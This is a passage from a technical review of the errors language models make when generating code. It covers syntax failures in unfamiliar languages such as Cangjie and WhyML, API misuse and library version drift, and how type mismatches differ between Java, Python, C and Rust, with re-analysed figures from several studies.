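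The most extreme result comes from *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested models on FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. On the Instruct-100 benchmark, models with up to 756 billion parameters wrote no syntactically valid FORM programs unless the prompt included documentation, so size alone doesn't make up for a grammar that a model hasn't seen.

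### CangjieBench: supplying the grammar

If unfamiliar grammar causes the errors, putting the grammar in the prompt should prevent many of them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, tried this with Cangjie, a language Huawei released in 2024 for apps on its HarmonyOS operating system.

CangjieBench is a benchmark of 248 tasks translated by hand from Python into Cangjie. It includes all 164 HumanEval functions and 84 of the 100 ClassEval tasks, which require whole classes. Six models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, attempted each task once with no help, then again with a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's grammar in the prompt, and again with passages retrieved from Cangjie documentation or existing Cangjie code. Three of the models also worked as agents that could read the documentation, run the compiler and revise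 their code.

Without help, GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the tasks, and Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, solved 15.3%. Nearly every program that compiled also passed its tests, so almost all the failures were programs that didn't compile.

One author read 788 programs that GPT-5 had got wrong when working from text descriptions. Grouping them by recurring patterns produced six categories, and the researchers added a seventh for programs that ran out of time. Two other language models, given the same instructions, then used the compiler or runtime output to label all 10,941 failures in the study. Each program got one label, for its first failure, and the two models agreed on about 99% of the labels.

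The table gives each category's share of failures for the six models, working from text descriptions.

| Category | What it covers | No help | Grammar in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign syntax | constructs from another language that Cangjie rejects | 83.9% | 30.0% |
| API or library | names that don't exist, wrong form of call | 12.4% | 34.6% |
| Type or mutability | mismatched types, changes to fixed values | 2.6% | 16.3% |
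| Duplicate definition | something defined twice, such as a second `main` | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Runtime exception | crash while running | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Logic error | wrong output in a test | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| Timeout | did not finish | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Number of failures | | 1,414 | 944 |

The foreign syntax came from languages the models could write well. The models wrote `if x > 0:` without the parentheses that Cangjie requires, Python loops such as `for i in range(n)`, and Rust's `|acc, x|` notation for small unnamed functions.

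With the grammar summary, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 4.8% to 50.4%, and it solved 96.3% of HumanEval tasks within ten attempts. For short functions, then, GPT-5 could already solve the problem and lacked only the language. It solved 42.9% of ClassEval tasks within ten attempts, so the language was not the only obstacle there.

Retrieved passages helped less, and 57% to 61% of the remaining failures still involved syntax from other languages. For one task that needed string slicing, the search returned documentation about lists, and the model wrote `substring`, which Cangjie doesn't have.

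In a second version of the experiment, the models translated a correct Python solution, and this could make their results worse. With the grammar summary in the prompt, GPT-5 solved 44.5% of the HumanEval tasks this way, compared with 64.0% from the text description alone. The share of its programs that compiled fell by about as much, from 67.1% to 45.1%, which suggests that it was copying Python idioms. Across the six models, API errors made up 42% of failures in this version, foreign syntax 27% and type errors 17%.

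These results support the idea that grammar is easy to learn because it is small. A summary of about 2,000 tokens, too short to describe a language's libraries, removed roughly three-quarters of the foreign-syntax failures. The summary did touch on library matters such as strings, hash maps and sorting, so the improvement may not be due to grammar alone.

### Masking

In the table above, the API share almost triples when the prompt includes the grammar. This increase does not by itself show that the summary made the models worse at calling functions.

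Part of the rise in the share of API errors is arithmetic. Of the 1,414 failures without help, about 1,186 (83.9%) had foreign syntax and about 175 (12.4%) had API errors. If the 1,186 programs had all been correct, 228 failures would remain, and the same 175 API errors would make up 77% of them.

Syntax errors also mask type errors. The compiler rejects a program with foreign syntax before it checks types, so any type errors in the program are counted only once the syntax is correct.

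The effect is large enough to estimate. With six models and 248 tasks, each condition has 1,488 programs. Multiplying the published shares by the number of failures gives approximate counts.

| | No help | Grammar in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1,488 | 1,488 |
| Stopped by foreign syntax | 1,186 | 283 |
| Got past that stage | 302 | 1,205 |
| of which: API errors | 175 | 327 |
| of which: type errors | 37 | 154 |
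| of which: other failures | 16 | 180 |
| of which: correct | 74 | 544 |

Without help, 37 of the 302 programs that got past the syntax stage, or about 12%, had a type error. At that rate, 1,205 programs would have produced about 147 type errors, close to the actual 154. Type errors grew from 2.6% to 16.3% of failures, although the models were hardly more likely to make one.

API errors followed a different pattern. Their count rose to 327, but the old rate of 58% would have produced about 700. The rate fell by about half, probably because the summary explained a few common library types.

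Both estimates are approximate because the models wrote new programs for the second condition instead of repairing the old ones, and because a disproportionate share of the 302 programs that got through without help came from Kimi-K2. The close match for type errors may be partly due to chance.

Following one program through its repairs avoids this problem. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2024) describes a HumanEval solution that was meant to round numbers up and sum their squares. Python first reported a SyntaxError for an unclosed square bracket. After the researchers closed it, the program raised a TypeError because it passed a whole sequence to `int()`, which converts one value at a time. After they fixed that too, the program passed every test. A tally of first errors would count this program only as a syntax error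 and miss the TypeError.

Shares can mislead in the same way when we compare models. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, type errors make up 29.4% of the C++ compilation errors from gpt-oss:120b and 22.9% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5 14B, although the larger model made only 30 type errors and the smaller one made 569. The larger model almost never forgot an import, so its few type errors are a larger share of its total.

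### Gaps in library knowledge: the Why3 study

Cangjie is entirely new to the models. Why3, a tool for proving that a program meets a formal specification, has been public for more than a decade, but few people write code in its language, WhyML.

In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten Python functions and their specifications into WhyML, and Why3 tried to prove each one. If Why3 reported an error, the model received the message and its earlier attempts and tried again, up to ten attempts in total. Simple functions took 1.5 attempts on average, those with `for` loops 4, and those with `while` loops 5.5. Only the proof of a bubble sort still failed after ten attempts.

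About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge, mostly of Why3's libraries. The model referred to library modules that don't exist and used functions without importing them. By Danial and Khan's count, about 30% were syntax errors, 19% semantic errors and 3% type errors. The model seems to have known WhyML's grammar better than its libraries, as the long-tail explanation predicts.

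The 30% depends on a broad definition of syntax errors, though. Danial and Khan list the functions in which each error message appeared, which gives 21 combinations of message and function. Ten of these are knowledge gaps, six syntax, four semantic and one a type error, close to the published percentages. Only one of the six syntax messages contains the words "syntax error". Three report that a whole number "cannot be applied", meaning that the code tried to use it as a function. One is for a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, which is parameter misuse on the definitions used here. The last is for Python's division sign, which had no meaning in that program. On a strict definition, syntax errors would make up about 5% of the total, but with 21 cases from one model, none of these percentages is precise.

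### How counting rules move the figure

How common syntax errors appear depends most on whether missing imports are counted among them. Dou and colleagues, who do count them, report syntax bugs in less than 10% of most models' programs. The exception is Llama-3 on HumanEval+, which failed 48.2% of the tasks. Syntax errors account for about 22% of those failures if missing imports count and none if they don't.

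The "under 10%" figure has also changed meaning as others repeated it. Huynh and Lin give it as a share of all errors, but Dou and colleagues' percentages are fractions of all programs, including correct ones. Huynh and Lin also give 40% as the share of syntax errors in another study, but that is Wang and colleagues' figure for fault locations.

Even with a strict definition, the share of syntax errors depends on which failures are counted. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, tested open models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. Syntax errors made up 6% of compilation errors, and failed type checks made up the other 94%. Syntax errors accounted for 3.5% of all programs that didn't work.

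A taxonomy can also leave out syntax errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* removed "Syntax Error" and "Missing delimiters" from the taxonomy it adapted, and added "Missing imports". An unclosed bracket would presumably go under "Other", which holds only 1.6% to 3.6% of compilation errors, depending on the language. That share is only a rough upper limit on syntax errors, because in a check against human labels the automatic classifier recognised between 25% and 69% of the programs that belonged in "Other".

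### Truncated output and faulty extraction

Some syntax errors have little to do with the model's answer. Wen and colleagues ran 14 models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of CodeLlama and Phi, on HumanEval ten times each and collected 12,837 failures. Python reported a syntax or indentation error for 771 of these (6.0%), not counting missing imports.

In one study, the models often finished the requested function and then kept writing others until they reached the length limit. The last function broke off in the middle, and that syntax error stopped the finished function from running too. In one program, the requested function failed because of unclosed brackets in two other functions that it never called.

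Wen and colleagues wrote a script that evens out the indentation, deletes functions from the end of the file until the rest compiles, and adds missing imports. It removed 99.7% of the syntax and indentation errors on HumanEval and all of them on MBPP. The script can't fix a bracket error inside a function it keeps, so most of the original syntax errors were probably outside the code the task called for. Many of the repaired programs still failed their tests, but Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 52.0% of HumanEval with the full script and 42.3% without the step that deletes surplus functions.

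The way an evaluation program trims a model's output also affects the kind of error it records. In one program the first function was a helper, so a rule that kept only the first function would have deleted the function under test, and Python would have reported a NameError. If a model answers conversationally and the evaluation program leaves a line such as "Here is the function:" in the file, Python reports a SyntaxError even if the code below it is correct.

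The table brings the syntax figures together with the rule behind each.

| Study | Language and models | Syntax errors | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Python, 14 models | 6.0% of failures | first error only; missing imports excluded; surplus code after the answer included |
| Tambon and colleagues | Python, 3 models | 6.1% of labels, about 9% of faulty programs | several labels per program |
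| Dou and colleagues | Python, Llama-3 on HumanEval+ | 22% of failures, or 0% without imports | first error only; missing imports included |
| Mündler and colleagues | TypeScript, open models | 6% of compilation errors, 3.5% of all failures | type errors excluded |
| Giagnorio and colleagues | nine languages, 4 models | typically under 10% of failures; Java about 30%; Gleam and MoonBit mostly two-thirds or more | program cannot be parsed |
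| Cheng and colleagues | Cangjie, 6 models | 84% of failures, or 30% with the grammar in the prompt | first failure only; constructs from other languages |
| Danial and Khan | WhyML, Claude Sonnet 4 | about 30% of errors, or 5% on a strict definition | some type, name and argument errors included |
| *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* | FORM, models up to 756 billion parameters | every program on Instruct-100 | no documentation in the prompt |

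## How do models misuse APIs and their parameters?

Once the models in the Cangjie experiment had a summary of the language's grammar, API errors became their largest error category. Models call functions that don't exist or don't suit the task, pass the wrong arguments or put them in the wrong places, and mishandle the checks or clean-up that some calls need. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) defines misuse as any deviation from an API's intended use. This includes arguments of the wrong data type, which compilers report as type errors.

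### Seven ways to get a call wrong

| Form of misuse | Python example | What is wrong | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that doesn't exist | `statistics.average(xs)` | the real name is `mean` | type checker or execution |
| Real function, wrong for the job | `statistics.median(xs)` | the task asks for the mean | only a test |
| Required argument missing | `text.replace("-")` | no replacement text | type checker or execution |
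| Surplus or misnamed argument | `round(price, digits=2)` | the parameter is `ndigits` | type checker or execution |
| Arguments in the wrong order | `re.split(text, ",")` | the separator should come first | only a test |
| Valid argument, wrong value | `datetime.strptime("05/12/2026", "%m/%d/%Y")` | the date is 5 December, so the day comes first | usually only a test |
| Missing check or clean-up | `f = open("log.txt", "w"); f.write(text)` | nothing closes the file | often not even a test |

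All seven lines follow Python's grammar, so the parser accepts them. A type checker compares each call with the function's declared parameters without running the code. It can catch the invented function, the missing argument and the misnamed one if it has type information for the library. For `text.replace("-")`, it also has to know that `text` is a string. Otherwise, these errors appear only when the line runs. If a function accepts any keyword argument, a misnamed one may cause no error at all.

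Whether a test exposes the other forms depends on its data. If `text` is `"a,b"`, the swapped call to `re.split` returns a list containing only a comma, and Python raises no error because both arguments are strings. Swapping arguments of different types usually fails immediately, as in `isinstance(int, 5)`, where the second argument has to be a type.

The date example returns 12 May without raising an error. With `"25/12/2026"`, the same format string raises a ValueError because there is no month 25. The same mistake can therefore count as semantic deviation or as a runtime error, depending on which date the test uses.

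An unclosed file is the hardest error to notice because standard Python usually closes a file soon after the program stops using it, so a short test passes. Problems appear in long-running programs that keep many files open.

### One missing call at a time

Many programmers encounter these errors when their editor suggests the next few words of code. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) studied this setting in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, using StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot, which ran on a model derived from GPT-4. They took 3,000 Python APIs and 3,000 Java APIs from GitHub code and hid part of each call.

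In the infilling task, the model received the code before the call and the call's arguments, and had to supply the function's name, such as `get` in `requests.get(url)`. In the completion task, it received the code up to the call's opening bracket and had to supply the arguments. The three models produced 36,000 answers in total.

The researchers had no working copies of the projects, so they couldn't run the answers. Instead, they checked whether each answer had the same structure as the developer's original code. For function names, the models' answers matched in 64% to 85% of Python cases and 44% to 61% of Java cases. Results for arguments were similar. Qwen2.5-Coder had the most matches in all four settings.

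An exact match is a strict test, because there is often more than one good way to write a call. Two annotators therefore read a sample of the mismatches and sorted them into four categories:

- Intent misuse is a real function that does the wrong thing. To find the point farthest from another, one model called `np.abs`, which removes the minus signs from a vector's components but doesn't compute its length.
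- Hallucination is a function or argument that doesn't exist, such as `MathTools.setCubic` in a Java robotics project.
- A missing item is a required call or argument that the model left out.
- Redundancy is an unnecessary one, such as calling `initialize()` after a function that already does the initialising.

The table gives the lowest and highest share among the three models.

| Label | Python names | Python arguments | Java names | Java arguments |
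|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 29–41% | 23–31% | 27–35% | 34–43% |
| Intent misuse | 24–30% | 6–7% | 21–27% | 4–6% |
| Missing item | 3–8% | 25–29% | 11–13% | 13–15% |
| Redundancy | 5–7% | 11–15% | 10–12% | 6–8% |
| Acceptable after all | 20–33% | 20–34% | 17–31% | 28–43% |

These are shares of the mismatches, not of all calls, and up to 43% of the mismatches were not misuse. The annotators agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.97). The paper gives two sizes for the labelled set, 1,200 in the method description and 6,701 in the abstract, so the margin of error is unclear.

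Models commonly choose a real function that doesn't suit the task, but their argument errors more often involve inventing arguments or leaving them out. In Python, Copilot and Qwen2.5-Coder omitted arguments slightly more often than they invented them.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that Copilot hallucinated somewhat less than StarCoder. In Python, hallucinations did make up a smaller share of Copilot's argument mismatches (25.0% against 31.3%), but Copilot had mismatches in more of its calls (34.8% against 22.9%). Copilot therefore hallucinated arguments in about 8.7% of calls and StarCoder in about 7.2%, the products of these figures. Copilot also hallucinated Python function names in a larger share of calls, although hallucinations made up a smaller share of its function name mismatches.

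Some of the hallucinations are also weak evidence of how well a model knows libraries. In one Java example, the model wrote `R.array.navigation_main_menu_titles` where the developer had written `R.array.navigation_main_titles`. An Android project's own resource files define such names, so a model that can't see those files can only guess, however well it knows Android. Lack of context may also explain why all three models failed to match the same 721 of the 3,000 Java function names.

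### What the categories add to repair

Zhuo and colleagues then built Dr.Fix, a repair method that prompts a model step by step to look for a misuse, assign it to one of the four categories, explain why it is wrong and propose a correction. They tested it on 524 misuses in code generated by StarCoder and Copilot.

GPT-4o restored the developer's version in 120 cases when simply asked to repair any misuse it found, and in 293 cases with Dr.Fix. Dr.Fix without the category definitions and examples reached 276, so about nine-tenths of the gain came from working in steps. Labels made more difference in the repair test by Wang and colleagues, but there a person had already found each fault and chosen the label.

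The categories did more to reduce false alarms. On 100 snippets that contained no misuse, GPT-4o with the plain prompt raised no alarm for only 3%. This rose to 70% with the stepwise version and 84% when the categories were added to it. Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct and Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 67% and 46%, respectively. False alarms matter for any tool that runs on ordinary code, because most of that code is presumably correct.

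### Missing checks in Java, 2024

Hiding a name or an argument can't test whether a model remembers the code that should surround a call. Zhong and Wang (2024) had studied this earlier in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI. They collected 1,208 questions about 18 Java APIs from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5 and two versions of DeepSeek-Coder.

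A checking program extracted the sequence of calls and control structures from each answer and compared it with 41 rules. A rule might require a program to check that a file exists before creating it, to close a file after writing, or to catch the error that a call can raise. The checker never ran the code, and an answer could break a rule even if it did what the user wanted.

GPT-4 broke an API usage rule in 62.1% of all its answers, the figure later papers usually quote. Among answers that compiled, the rate was 68.8% for GPT-4 and 63.0% for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 had a misuse rate of only 7.3% when it had no example to follow, but only 9% of its answers contained code that compiled.

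Zhong and Wang kept only questions whose Stack Overflow answers contained a misuse, so the sample was not random. The rules are also imperfect. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 at first wrote to a file without catching errors, and Zhong and Wang present its later answer as correct because it catches them. But as printed, the later answer no longer closes the file, so the text might never be written to disk.

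In the study, GPT-3.5's misuse rate fell from 63.0% to 38.6% after it saw one correct example that used the same API. Giving it the rules in plain English instead left the rate at 65.0%. GPT-3.5 could write the checks, but usually left them out unless it had an example to copy.

The models in that study are long out of date, but newer ones still misuse APIs. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), a study of Java functions for encryption and secure connections, found misuse in 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama 3.3's. The tasks differ from the 2024 ones, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether models have improved.

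### Where wrong calls come from

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One cause of API misuse is rarity in the training data. A model that has seen a function only a few times tends to use a more common one instead. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o mini had the documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values` in its prompt, but called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. The evidence for rarity as a cause is mostly indirect, since outsiders can't count how often a function appears in most models' training data.

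Another cause is confusion between libraries that do similar jobs. `statistics.average` is a plausible mistake because NumPy has an `average` function. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which examined repositories and programmers' conversations with AI, suggests that this confusion causes some of the calls with wrong parameters. In one conversation, the faulty code contained `keyboard.is_pressed(20)`. Windows uses 20 as its code for Caps Lock, but the Python library `keyboard` treats numbers as hardware scan codes, in which 20 is the letter T. That would explain the error, but it is an interpretation of a single case, not an experimental result.

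Models also copy API misuse from human-written code. According to an earlier study that Zhong and Wang cite, 31% of code examples in Stack Overflow answers contained API misuse. A model trained on such examples would learn to leave out the checks, which is consistent with the improvement from a single good example.

The cause with the most experimental evidence is that libraries change.

### When the library has changed

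*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) contains 328 Python problems, each tied to a particular version of one of 26 libraries. One problem requires a plot drawn with seaborn 0.13.0, in which `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` have replaced the parameter `bw`. GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`. The problem's test rejects the old name with an AssertionError, so a classification by symptom would label this a functional bug, although the cause is a misnamed argument.

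The strongest models in the study, including OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Showing models the error message and letting them try again added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for most of them, and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 44% to 68%. All the versions dated from 2014 to 2023, within the training period of most of the models, so the models had probably seen the right version along with the others.

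Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale and with newer models in *LibEvoBench*. They recorded which functions and parameters existed in each of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. A program could then look up every wrong answer and classify it, without human judgement, as a real function that was wrong for the task, something from another version, or something that had never existed.

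The table gives the results for PyTorch functions that changed between versions. Models received real code, a description of the function and the version number when asked for a function's name, but had to list all the parameters from memory.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Function name:** correct | 62.9% | 90.4% |
| real, but the wrong function | 20.1% | 5.1% |
| from another version | 0.1% | 0.4% |
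| never existed | 15.6% | 3.7% |
| **Parameters:** correct | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| from another version | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| never existed | 27.0% | 6.5% |

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. When GPT-5.5 gets a name wrong, it more often picks a real function than invents one, and a type checker would accept many of the real ones. When models confuse versions, the error is almost always in the parameters. This confusion was rarer when models wrote actual calls, because they tended to leave out parameters they were unsure of.

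Stating the version in the prompt did not measurably improve scores, while describing the function added 10 to 20 points. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed than on those that hadn't. None of the models had tools or, in the main test, extra reasoning time. Repeating the PyTorch part with reasoning raised the scores of three models, but the gap still widened towards newer releases.

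The age of the training data is only part of the explanation. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarises earlier work that treated it as the main reason models recommend outdated functions, but Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to a model's training cutoff did not explain the decline. Training on a corpus that mixes ten versions of PyTorch does little to teach a model to tell them apart. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the data for Anthropic's current models runs to June 2026. More recent data will help with new functions, but it won't by itself teach a model which parameters belong to which release.

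Strong models can also do worse on a middle version of a library than on an older or newer one. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, had 17 models write 50 small programs for three versions of Qiskit, a quantum computing library. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 72% for version 0.43, 43% for version 1.3 and 85% for version 2.0. The 43% probably exaggerates the problem, because programs that ran correctly but triggered a warning about an outdated function counted as failures, and the stronger models typically failed this way. Weaker models mostly failed on broken imports.

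Putting documentation in the prompt can help when a model's knowledge of an API is out of date. Ashik and colleagues tested this on 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023, using 11 models trained before then. Among programs that tried to use the new API, 42.55% ran when the prompt included only a short description of the change, and 66.36% ran when it included full documentation. When programs that ignored the change are included, the published counts for all 2,970 programs give about 34% and 58%, respectively. These percentages count any program that ran without an error, so fewer may have been correct.

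Functions whose parameters or return values had changed were harder for the models than new ones. Among programs that used the new API but still crashed under the best prompt, 26.6% had wrong parameters. In one, GPT-4o mini passed `rule='genz-malek'` to SciPy's `cubature` function. Ashik and colleagues call this an invented value, but it is one letter off from `genz-malik`, a real SciPy rule.

When a library moves its functions, generated code can fail at the import, before it calls anything. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 Python files generated by models including Mistral and DeepSeek and found at least one import error in 84 of them. Of the 228 errors, 93 were real components imported from the wrong place, 79 were missing imports and 28 were imports of things that don't exist. The rest were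 outdated or unused imports. The tasks used frameworks such as LangChain, which change unusually fast, so 84% is not a typical rate.

GPT-5.2 made the same kind of mistake, importing LangChain's PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders` after the reader had moved to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. When Majdoub and colleagues added agents that looked up the documentation and checked the result, library errors fell by 38% to 55% across five models, including GPT-5.

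### Do categories made for people fit models?

Zhuo and colleagues started from a scheme that other researchers had developed to classify how human programmers misuse deep learning libraries. It has four kinds of violation: missing, redundant, replaced and outdated. Such a scheme might steer annotators towards human mistakes and away from mistakes peculiar to models. The kappa of 0.97 doesn't rule this out, since it measures only agreement between annotators.

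The results partly support the objection. Researchers often build taxonomies of human errors from corrections in a project's history, and programmers rarely save code that calls a nonexistent function, because it fails the first time they run it. A model that only suggests text doesn't run its code, so these calls can remain in its output. Zhuo and colleagues had to add two categories, hallucination and intent misuse, which account for roughly 68% to 90% of the genuine misuses of function names.

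Zhuo and colleagues point out that both additions could fit into the old scheme. An invented function can count as the right one missing, and an unsuitable function as a replacement. However, this would hide a practical difference, because a program can detect an invented function by looking up its name, but not an unsuitable one.

Other human categories fit well. Models leave out required arguments, and the checks that GPT-4 skipped were ones that people skipped too.

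Zhuo and colleagues lost more by dropping the "outdated" category, which they did because a single snippet doesn't reveal which version of a library it uses. Without that category, a parameter from an old release could be classed as a hallucination or even as acceptable. The results from LibEvoBench suggest that this matters little for function names and more for parameters, where answers from another version generally made up 6% to 14% of what models recalled. Neither scheme has a separate category for arguments in the wrong order, so these figures don't show how often models swap them.

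## How do type mismatches vary with the programming language?

Passing an argument of the wrong data type is one kind of API misuse, but type mismatches also occur in arithmetic, comparisons and return values. The number researchers find depends on the language, because languages differ in when they check types and how they handle mismatches.

### Static and dynamic typing

In a statically typed language such as Java, C, C++ or Rust, the compiler works out the type of every variable and expression and checks that the types fit together before the program runs. In a dynamically typed language such as Python, a variable can hold a value of any type. Each value carries its own type, which Python checks only when it uses the value.

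Languages also differ in how readily they convert one type to another. C is statically typed, but if a function needs a whole number and receives a decimal one, C drops the fraction and the code still compiles. Java requires an explicit conversion in this case. Rust requires one even to turn a 32-bit whole number into a 64-bit one.

Suppose a program must return the first half of a word, including the middle letter if the length is odd. For "weather" the answer is "weat". The program divides the length by 2.0 and stores the result, 3.5, in a variable called `half` without rounding it up.

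| Language | Faulty code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Java | `word.substring(0, half)` | compiler reports "incompatible types: possible lossy conversion from double to int" |
| Python | `word[:half]` | `TypeError: slice indices must be integers or None or have an __index__ method` |
| C | `strncpy(out, word, half)` | no error; the program copies three letters, "wea" |

All three programs have the same root cause, a decimal number where the language needs a whole one. The symptom is a compilation error in Java, a runtime error in Python and a semantic deviation in C.

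If the only test word were "rain", the C program would copy "ra" and pass. Java and Python would still report an error, because 2.0 is a decimal number even though its fractional part is zero.

Static typing doesn't catch every such mistake. In Java, dividing the integer 7 by the integer 2 gives 3, so a function that averages integers can compile and run but lose the fraction. Python programmers can add type annotations and run a separate checker, which would flag `word[:half]` before the program starts.

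### Compilation errors in four languages

The largest comparison across languages is *Unreliable in Practice?*, which Nogueira, Vieira and Campos published in August 2026. Seven models each made five attempts at 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust with a plain prompt, and five more with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept the 86,726 programs that failed to compile (52,669) or crashed (34,057), and used a language model to sort them by cause.

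The design implies 57,785 attempts for each combination of language and prompt. Across both prompts, about 20% of Rust programs failed to compile, compared with 11% in C, 9% in C++ and 6% in Java.

These are the main compilation errors with the plain prompt. The last row divides the type errors by the number of attempts.

| | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible types | 1,358 (20.3%) | 1,551 (43.0%) | 1,497 (21.9%) | 5,616 (43.4%) |
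| Missing import | 3,795 (56.6%) | 292 (8.1%) | 2,432 (35.5%) | 2,656 (20.5%) |
| Undeclared variable | 410 (6.1%) | 566 (15.7%) | 713 (10.4%) | 490 (3.8%) |
| Undeclared function | 454 (6.8%) | 64 (1.8%) | 1,150 (16.8%) | 177 (1.4%) |
| Ownership and lifetime | 2 (0.0%) | 0 | 0 | 2,165 (16.7%) |
| All compilation errors | 6,706 | 3,611 | 6,850 | 12,942 |
| Type errors per 100 attempts | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 9.7 |

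The percentages are shares of errors, not of programs. "Incompatible types" covers wrong operands as well as wrong arguments, which is close to the definition of type mismatch used here. One Java program applied the remainder operator `%` to a `BigInteger`, a type for very large whole numbers that has its own remainder method.

Type errors make up almost the same share of errors in Java and Rust, but for different reasons. Java's rate of type errors is about the same as that of C and C++, but they make up a larger share of its errors because the models rarely forgot a Java import. Rust's rate of type errors is about four times as high as Java's.

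The gap in imports exists because a C or C++ program needs an `#include` line even to print a word, while Java and Rust load their most common types automatically. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, used the number type `uint32_t` in C++ without including `<cstdint>`, the file that defines it.

The researchers attribute Rust's type errors to its strict type system and to the smaller amount of Rust in training data. The study can't separate these explanations. The first is easy to believe, since mixing 32-bit and 64-bit numbers in a contest program is legal in the other three languages but needs explicit conversions in Rust.

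Rust also has rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data and how long other parts may use it. Violations of these rules made up 16.7% of the Rust errors. This is probably an undercount, because the compiler generally checks ownership in a function only after the types are right, so a type error can hide an ownership error.

Type errors rose from 29.4% of compilation errors on the easiest problems to about 34% on the other three difficulty levels, while missing imports fell from 38.9% to 25.7%. Longer programs have more variables and calls whose types have to agree, but they don't need many more imports.

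### Differences between models

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of language. Each model made 8,255 attempts in C++ with the plain prompt.

| Model | All C++ compilation errors | Incompatible types | Missing import |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss:120b | 102 | 30 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 49 | 198 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 15 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 970 | 227 | 542 |
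| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 16B | 1,019 | 198 | 571 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1,211 | 270 | 620 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 569 | 1,331 |

Qwen2.5 14B made 24 times as many compilation errors as GPT-oss:120b. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the fewest type errors, but it omitted so many imports that it ranks third overall.

Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is a version of Qwen2.5 14B with extra training on code. It made 61% fewer errors than Qwen2.5 14B, but type errors were about 23% of the total for both models. Training on code seems to have reduced every kind of error by about the same proportion.

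In C++, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the total number of errors from 6,706 to 5,909. Missing imports fell by about 1,400, while undeclared functions rose from 454 to about 740. The number of type errors barely changed.

None of the seven models is close to the strongest of December 2026, and GPT-oss:120b's 102 errors suggest that a current model would make few errors on these problems. Errors are more common on harder tasks and in rarer languages. Mündler and colleagues cite a public benchmark of difficult Rust tasks on which 18% of programs from OpenAI's o1-mini failed to compile, 27% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% from DeepSeek R1. In OCaml and Haskell, two less common languages with demanding type systems, 40% to 60% of programs failed to compile for every model tested. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025.

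### Mistakes that only some languages report

The crashes in *Unreliable in Practice?* show how much the programming language affects which errors a researcher can count. Integer overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for its number type, is closely related to a type mismatch because the usual fix is to choose a larger type.

A 32-bit whole number goes up to 2,147,483,647, so 10 to the power of 10 doesn't fit. Java drops the highest binary digits and gives 1,410,065,408. C usually gives the same wrong answer, although its standard leaves the result undefined. Rust stops the program with an error in debug mode, which programmers use during development. Python's whole numbers grow as needed, so it gets the right answer.

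Overflow accounted for 2,508 crashes in Rust (44.0% of its runtime errors), 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. The gap is probably due to most overflows in the other languages producing a wrong number without a crash, rather than to the models being so much worse at arithmetic in Rust.

The Rust count isn't a good estimate of the hidden overflows in C. Rust stores list positions as numbers that can't be negative, so subtracting 1 from position 0 counts as an overflow. The same step in C would usually give −1, which may be harmless. The study doesn't report how many of the 2,508 were of this kind.

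Input handling follows a similar pattern. Contest programs read text and convert it to numbers, and the models often guessed its layout wrongly. This caused 1,264 crashes in Rust and 1,045 in Java, but only 69 in C++ and 36 in C, where the usual input functions skip spaces and blank lines and carry on, sometimes with the wrong values. The difference in these crashes accounts for about 40% of the gap between Java's 4,051 runtime errors and C++'s 1,616, so Java's higher total partly reflects better error reporting.

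The study excludes programs that ran but gave wrong answers, because judging them requires knowing what the program should do. It therefore does not count the mistakes in C that produced no error. It also excludes Python, which checks names and types at runtime, because this would have made compilation errors harder to separate from runtime errors.

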